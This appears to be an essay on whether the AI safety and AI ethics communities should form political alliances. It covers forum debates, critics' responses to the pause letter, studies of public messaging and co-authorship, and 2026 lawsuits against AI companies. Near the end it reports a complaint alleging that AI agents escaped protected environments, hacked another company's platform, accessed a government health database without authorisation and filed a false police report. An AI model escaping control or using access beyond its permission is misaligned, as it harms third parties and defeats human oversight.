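The fullest case against such alliances from the safety side predates Futerman's essay. Matthew Barnett (2022) posted *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* on 26 December 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to AI safety. He was responding to friends who wanted to support artists' campaigns against image generators to slow AI. Artists had staged a mass protest on the portfolio site ArtStation that month, and some were raising money for a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright rules.

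Barnett had little sympathy with their aim, since he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable. His main objection was that AI progress has no single speed that people can control. It depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so a campaign that blocks one leaves developers free to advance on the others. Restrictions also affect which kinds of AI developers build, and some kinds may be easier to align with human values than others. Rules that artists designed to protect their incomes would therefore make AI safer only by coincidence, he argued.

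Barnett thought restrictions on training data might make AI more dangerous. If Congress allowed companies to train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as work in the public domain, a model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and alignment researchers might lose access to data they needed. Bad rules would also be hard to replace once in force. So Barnett advised against backing a proposal just because it was "better than nothing", unless it was the only chance anyone would get. Futerman welcomed every regulatory hurdle, which is close to the reasoning Barnett warned against.

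Several readers thought Barnett was arguing against the wrong position. A commenter called scasper said he had argued against adopting the artists' programme, which nobody had proposed, rather than against joining them for specific purposes. scasper thought a rule should be judged by whether it hindered alignment research more than it hindered risky research, and saw no reason to think copyright rules would. scasper expected such rules to cut the companies' revenue and set legal precedents that might apply to other kinds of AI. Another commenter, c.trout, said the artists wanted a right to consent or be paid, and had not asked for a ban on copyrighted training data. Lauro Langosco thought a successful alliance would find the interests both groups shared and push for those. Barnett replied that he was "certainly not asking people to refuse to collaborate", but that he would not endorse, for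 example, paying for the artists' lobbyist.

Vanessa Kosoy's comment gave the clearest picture of how a well-meant limit could backfire. It compared three amounts of computing power and data:

- the least that developers would need to build transformative AI if they knew the right algorithms and made no attempt at alignment;
- a larger amount, which they would need to build an aligned version;
- the amount at which today's cruder methods might stumble into such a system by brute force, probably an unaligned one.

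Kosoy guessed that the brute-force amount was the largest of the three. In that case the best limit is just below it, high enough to allow aligned AI and low enough to prevent the accident. A stricter limit could make only unaligned AI possible. An even stricter one would allow more time, but governments that later relaxed it gradually would pass through the dangerous range. Kosoy concluded that the balance was uncertain. An ally who just wants less AI has no reason to care where the limit is set. This is a better argument for Barnett's caution than his own example of the antique chatbot.

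Barnett's essay also appeared on the EA Forum, where someone who had organised climate protests replied from experience that angry people would demand regulation whether or not the safety community joined them. It therefore made sense to approach them early with a decent proposal and work with whoever agreed. Barnett himself made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away. In that case, he wrote, helping vaguely friendly groups to pass poorly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". The exception applies to anyone who expects such AI by December 2027, five years after his post.

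Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written around the start of September 2025, extended the worry from bad rules to popular movements. He argued that a movement needs simple demands, which are hard to change because a change feels like betrayal, while useful AI policy has to keep changing with the technology. A movement built around the early 2023 demand for a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have become basically unworkable. A safety movement would also have to draw on people's existing worries about jobs, inequality or technology companies, and those worries could take it over. He preferred small groups with a narrow cause, such as artists and copyright. Futerman's message about unaccountable power would not go out of date so easily, but it is more exposed to a takeover, since Leicht expected general anti-corporate feeling to be among the forces that displace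 safety.

### The council and the charge of inaccuracy

The post came up again in November 2023 in an EA Forum thread, *JWS's Quick takes*. JWS (2023) feared that critics were starting to portray Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, as a sinister cabal, and thought that ignoring hostile critics had been a mistake. A commenter called titotal, who was more concerned about present harms, replied on 6 November that better rebuttals would not have helped. People working on those harms believed that the safety community ignored their concerns and was actively making the harms worse, and titotal thought they were at least partly right. The commenter said that almost nobody in that community had supported Gebru when she left Google, and called for "actual solidarity and bridge building".

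Mathers, now posting as Dr. David Mathers, asked what such an alliance would look like. Mathers said that saying nice things would change little, and might be dishonest if the speaker didn't believe them, while spending effective altruists' money on present harms would require an argument that the money would do more good there than elsewhere.

In reply, titotal described a hypothetical council in which 30% of members worry about present harms and 30% about existential risk. If the two groups spend their time attacking each other, neither gets anything. Together they have a majority and can pass one bill that deals with both concerns.

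The arithmetic assumes that nobody belongs to both groups and that nearly everyone in each will vote for the other's half of the bill. In a council of 100, the allies have 60 votes and need 51, so the bill fails if ten of them refuse. The arithmetic also assumes that the two halves don't conflict, that the alliance doesn't drive away supporters either group might have found among the other 40 members, and that the council votes on both halves at once, so neither group can get its own half passed and then abandon the other. Most importantly, both groups in the example have seats, while AI ethics and AI safety have few or none and have to persuade the people who hold them.

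Another participant, harfe, objected that the council did not match reality very well and that titotal had still not said what bridge-building involved. He or she asked whether the idea was that research on present harms was a better use of money than bed nets, or that funding it would win sympathy for later votes. A user called MvK then linked to Futerman's essay as a possible answer. After reading most of it, harfe was not satisfied, because it mainly argued that the communities should work together, which harfe didn't dispute. Some of its suggestions, such as protests and compute governance, were in harfe's view already under way and might be good ideas without any bridge-building.

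The more serious complaint was about accuracy. Futerman had written that the relevant question was whether concentrating power in and through AI was extremely risky, not whether AI would turn out to be a parrot or a superintelligence. harfe thought that most people worried about extinction would find that hard to accept, and that adopting the framing would mean "sacrifices in epistemics", or giving up some accuracy for the sake of unity. Futerman had already told Mathers that the distinction between a parrot and a superintelligence could matter to someone deciding whether to care about AI at all. A campaign that told the public it didn't matter would require its members from AI safety to say something they believed to be false.

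The same worry came up again when Joseph Miller announced what he believed was the first joint protest by different AI activist groups, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new organisation focused mainly on present harms. In his experience, most people in AI safety liked such coalitions in theory but had misgivings when they met the actual partners. One reply explained these misgivings by arguing that the policies that would substantially reduce the risk, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight AI chips, were too radical to be politically realistic unless their backers had a fairly accurate picture of the danger. Supporters who had joined over another issue would therefore not be enough.

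The council example avoids the charge of inaccuracy better than Futerman's essay does. The council members trade votes, so each can go on describing the danger exactly as they see it, without having to say that the other group's fear is reasonable or that both fears have the same cause. But they need to trust each other to keep the bargain, and titotal thought that distrust was already entrenched and that the best time to build the alliance had been several years earlier.

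JWS was willing to try only if the other side also moved towards the middle, and would not recommend acting alone without real trust in the other party. Another user, sphor, asked what the risk would be if nobody reciprocated, but got no reply. In titotal's council, the risk arises when the two halves come up for a vote on different days, because the group that votes first for the other's half has nothing left to trade.

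## Whether the alliance was wanted, needed and achieved

About two weeks after Futerman's post, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which sought to restrain the largest AI companies. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, include some of the best-known critics in AI ethics. Within days, all four publicly criticised the letter.

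### What the critics objected to

Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with a number of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared on the website of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. According to the summary above it, the acts of people and corporations cause the harms of "so-called AI", and regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

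The four also thought the letter's language was itself harmful. If campaigners describe a language model as a possible "digital mind", they argued, people will overestimate its abilities, and so trust its answers too much and blame it for what its makers did. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the four wrote. Futerman would probably have agreed, but he thought campaigners could use the prospect of catastrophe against the companies, while the four thought talk of an "AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" was a dangerous distraction.

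This makes cooperation harder than a disagreement about priorities would. Stix and Maas's legislators could vote for the same testing law for different reasons, because a law doesn't have to state them. But an open letter consists mostly of reasons, so someone who thinks those reasons mislead the public can't sign it, even if they like its recommendations. They might still support a watermarking bill that came out of it.

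Mitchell also objected to who had chosen the priorities. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter presented a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters, which included the Musk Foundation, a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Drafting the letter jointly might have addressed that complaint, but not the one about hype.

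Others made the same case against later warnings. After hundreds of industry leaders signed a 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI", an essay in Scientific American argued that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. It dismissed AI's potential to wipe out humanity as "imagined".

Bender has not softened her position. In January 2026, she argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near-future. If she is right, there is no single thing for "AI safety" to make safe. In a lecture the next month, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), she urged humanities scholars to speak up "with all others" about environmental impacts and exploitative labour, and to resist calls to use "AI" in their teaching. So she was open to allies on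 issues where the harm was already happening.

The AI Now Institute went further and helped organise a statement responding to the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI. In the institute's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, co-director Sarah Myers West says that AI is pushing down wages and harming the environment. She wants the public to have a say in "whether and under what conditions this technology gets used". That is close to Futerman's third aim, public scrutiny of whether and how to develop advanced AI. Critics in AI ethics were willing to campaign with others, but signing the pause letter meant campaigning against a danger they thought was imaginary.

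### How AI safety supporters explained the hostility

On the EA Forum, one supporter of AI safety told a more hopeful colleague that they had little chance of making progress unless AI became capable enough to make existential risk much more obvious. The commenter, who admitted to venting frustration, thought that Gebru would never see effective altruism positively and that any safety researcher who reached out should have "their shield at the ready". The commenter also said they had seen plenty of hostility from AI ethics towards AI safety and none in the other direction.

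Another participant explained why the critics might see it differently. People in AI safety had worked and socialised with the companies that built general-purpose models, had helped to make AGI a respectable subject, and had much more influence over those companies than AI ethics ever had. To someone working on the resulting harms, AI safety therefore looked like a powerful group that had done damage, and harsh words were one of the few ways to put pressure on it. On this account, most of the grievance was about AI safety's power and the damage it had done, which a count of insults on Twitter would leave out.

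Comments in the thread also undermined the claim that hostility ran only one way. One commenter described a group of AI ethics philosophers as competing for "funding and clout" and implied that they didn't understand how the models work. Another saw no evidence that most people who attend FAccT, one of the field's two main conferences, were hostile, and thought a few loud accounts were getting too much attention. Nobody in the thread spoke as a member of AI ethics, so most of this was guesswork about people who weren't in the discussion.

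### Whether one worry crowds out the other

If the distraction claim is true, critics in AI ethics have a good reason to refuse an alliance, since joining would help spread the message that takes attention from their work. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to the university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present threats such as discrimination or misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

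The headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of it, but no less concerned about present harms. Even after reading about extinction, they worried much less about it than about biased decisions and lost jobs.

The experiments count against the idea that frightening people about the end of the world makes them dismiss discrimination. They don't test Kate Crawford's 2016 complaint about where the money and the conferences went. Even if people can worry about both problems, the two still compete for foundation grants and parliamentary hearings, which are limited. Reading a few headlines is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. The experiments therefore remove one objection to the alliance without showing that either community needs the other.

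A second test suggests that AI safety needs popular allies more than those allies need AI safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that existential risk did badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers they cannot connect with their own lives.

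Campaigners ran this test. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, and they write as people who were moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger and want to move others. They have a stake in the subject, though people like them would hardly have hoped for this result. A good score for a message doesn't mean that anyone will turn up to a protest. The weak score for extinction also doesn't mean that people dismiss the risk, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI. People seem to share the concern when polled but do nothing about it. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide became prominent in late August 2025.

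The difference in what moves people may help explain why most of the invitations came from people worried about catastrophe. A group campaigning on extinction could gain a lot by adding child safety, which is already a popular message, while a child safety group would gain little by adding extinction. But the message test does not clearly favour AI ethics as a partner. Trippenbach and colleagues list AI bias and extinction among the stories that may seem abstract and remote from daily life. A safety campaigner who wanted more supporters would approach trade unions and parents' groups before researchers on algorithmic fairness.

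### Who writes papers with whom

Two studies have measured how far apart the two communities are in research. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified each author the same way, based on that author's combined papers.

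They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If two camps of similar size chose partners at random, about 50% would, so the separation is real. Yet 51.0% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers counted as mixed, which seems hard to reconcile with such a wide divide.

The other percentages in the study help to explain the overall figure of 83.1% for collaborations within a camp. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. All three figures fit a count with about 77 links between two ethics researchers and 36 between the camps for every 100 between two safety researchers. The safety figure is then 100 out of 136, the ethics figure 77 out of 113, and the overall figure 177 out of 213. This count has no mixed category. Mixed authors are either missing from it or sorted into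 one camp, so the 83.1% provides little evidence about the half of regular authors who work on both subjects.

"Mixed" is also a generous label, because a paper needs only one keyword from each list to qualify, and the safety list covers a field that includes ordinary robustness as well as existential risk. Even so, only 9.5% of papers were mixed. The connections between the fields also depended on very few people and papers. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7%.

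The second study looked at what papers say about the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. A language model scored the 3,536 with an available full text on how directly they addressed the other field and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. The scores put each paper in one of four groups:

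- disengagement, which they define as refusing to deal with the other side's substance (3,373 papers, or 95.4%);
- compartmentalised coexistence, in which each side acknowledges the other and carries on separately (72);
- critical bridging, in which people set out their disagreements and look for work they can share (59);
- radical confrontation, or trying to discredit the other side (32).

The definition of the largest group doesn't match how it was measured. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, which can happen for many innocent reasons. Someone measuring how often facial recognition misidentifies women of colour has no need to discuss whether a future system might deceive its testers. The 95.4% figure shows that the two fields rarely discuss each other, not how many researchers refuse to.

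The 32 confrontational papers make up less than 1% of the total. This supports the Forum commenter who doubted that most FAccT attendees were hostile, although reviewers probably remove some of the rudeness that people show online. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to be confrontational, so the hostility that safety supporters noticed does appear in the research, and safety papers were more likely to try to bridge the two fields.

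Neither study measures political cooperation, which is what Futerman asked for. Such cooperation doesn't require writing papers together, and researchers who work together may not oppose any company. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working on shared research problems and doubt that uniting the communities would always be feasible or desirable. One of Kasirzadeh's affiliations is Google DeepMind, which Futerman wanted the alliance to restrain.

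### Campaigns and lawsuits

The essay Futerman posted as Deogin called for "broad, coalitional politics" among people who "vastly disagree" about the harms. Such a coalition requires groups to agree on a demand and make it together. Groups can instead act in parallel, pressing the same company without consulting each other. The company may not notice the difference, but these groups haven't promised each other anything, so none has to soften its message or worry about betrayal. One Forum writer with long experience of campaigning on inequality and emissions thought this arrangement was better, and called it "supportive non-coordination".

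By 2026 some safety campaigners were making Futerman's argument in nearly his own terms. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First. McCoy regarded worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as symptoms of a larger problem, "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" trying to concentrate power in their companies. This is the same common-cause claim, but there is no sign that McCoy got it from Futerman, and people complained about unaccountable executives long before either of them did.

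Others wanted the allies for a different reason. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that campaigners had to take "side roads to get to the destination". An AI ethics researcher who suspected Baum of recruiting for the futurist side would probably take this as confirmation.

The coalition was still small. In March 2026 a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Transformer's article also describes women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi as among the groups worst hit by AI and least represented in AI safety. People in AI ethics have long worked on how these groups are treated.

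The states did more without an alliance. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters and offered guidance on self-harm. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over similar harms to users. They asked for financial penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless the company could ensure that the AI was aligned with human values.

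Each of these lawsuits combines a present harm with a central demand of AI safety. An attorney general can do that alone, without anyone having to negotiate over whose concern comes first. After Florida's September filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, though the timing doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the pause.

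The nearest thing to an organised alliance came on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) reasonably calls them a coalition, since they signed one complaint with one demand, that the court stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

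Their case relies partly on damage that AI has already done. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with hundreds of AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked another company's platform. It also describes an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Such incidents are both present harms and failures of human control, so campaigners no longer have to choose between the two subjects as they did in 2023. But these incidents are still very different from biased sentencing software or underpaid moderators.

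The plaintiffs also had to explain how the companies had injured them. The groups say the threat from advancing models forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Crawford had blamed a similar diversion on talk of catastrophe, but the plaintiffs blame the companies building the models.

The lawsuit resembles one of the more speculative tactics on Futerman's list, which was to sue the companies over their own statements about risk, though nothing suggests that the lawyers took the idea from him. The complaint summarises the companies' warnings and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It then quotes Sam Altman and Elon Musk on the possible end of the world or of civilisation, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes very badly. The Stochastic Parrots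 authors had spent years telling people not to believe such claims. Neither DAIR nor AI Now is among the plaintiffs, and anyone who shares Bender's view of "AI" would find it hard to sign a complaint that treats the companies' predictions about their technology as evidence.
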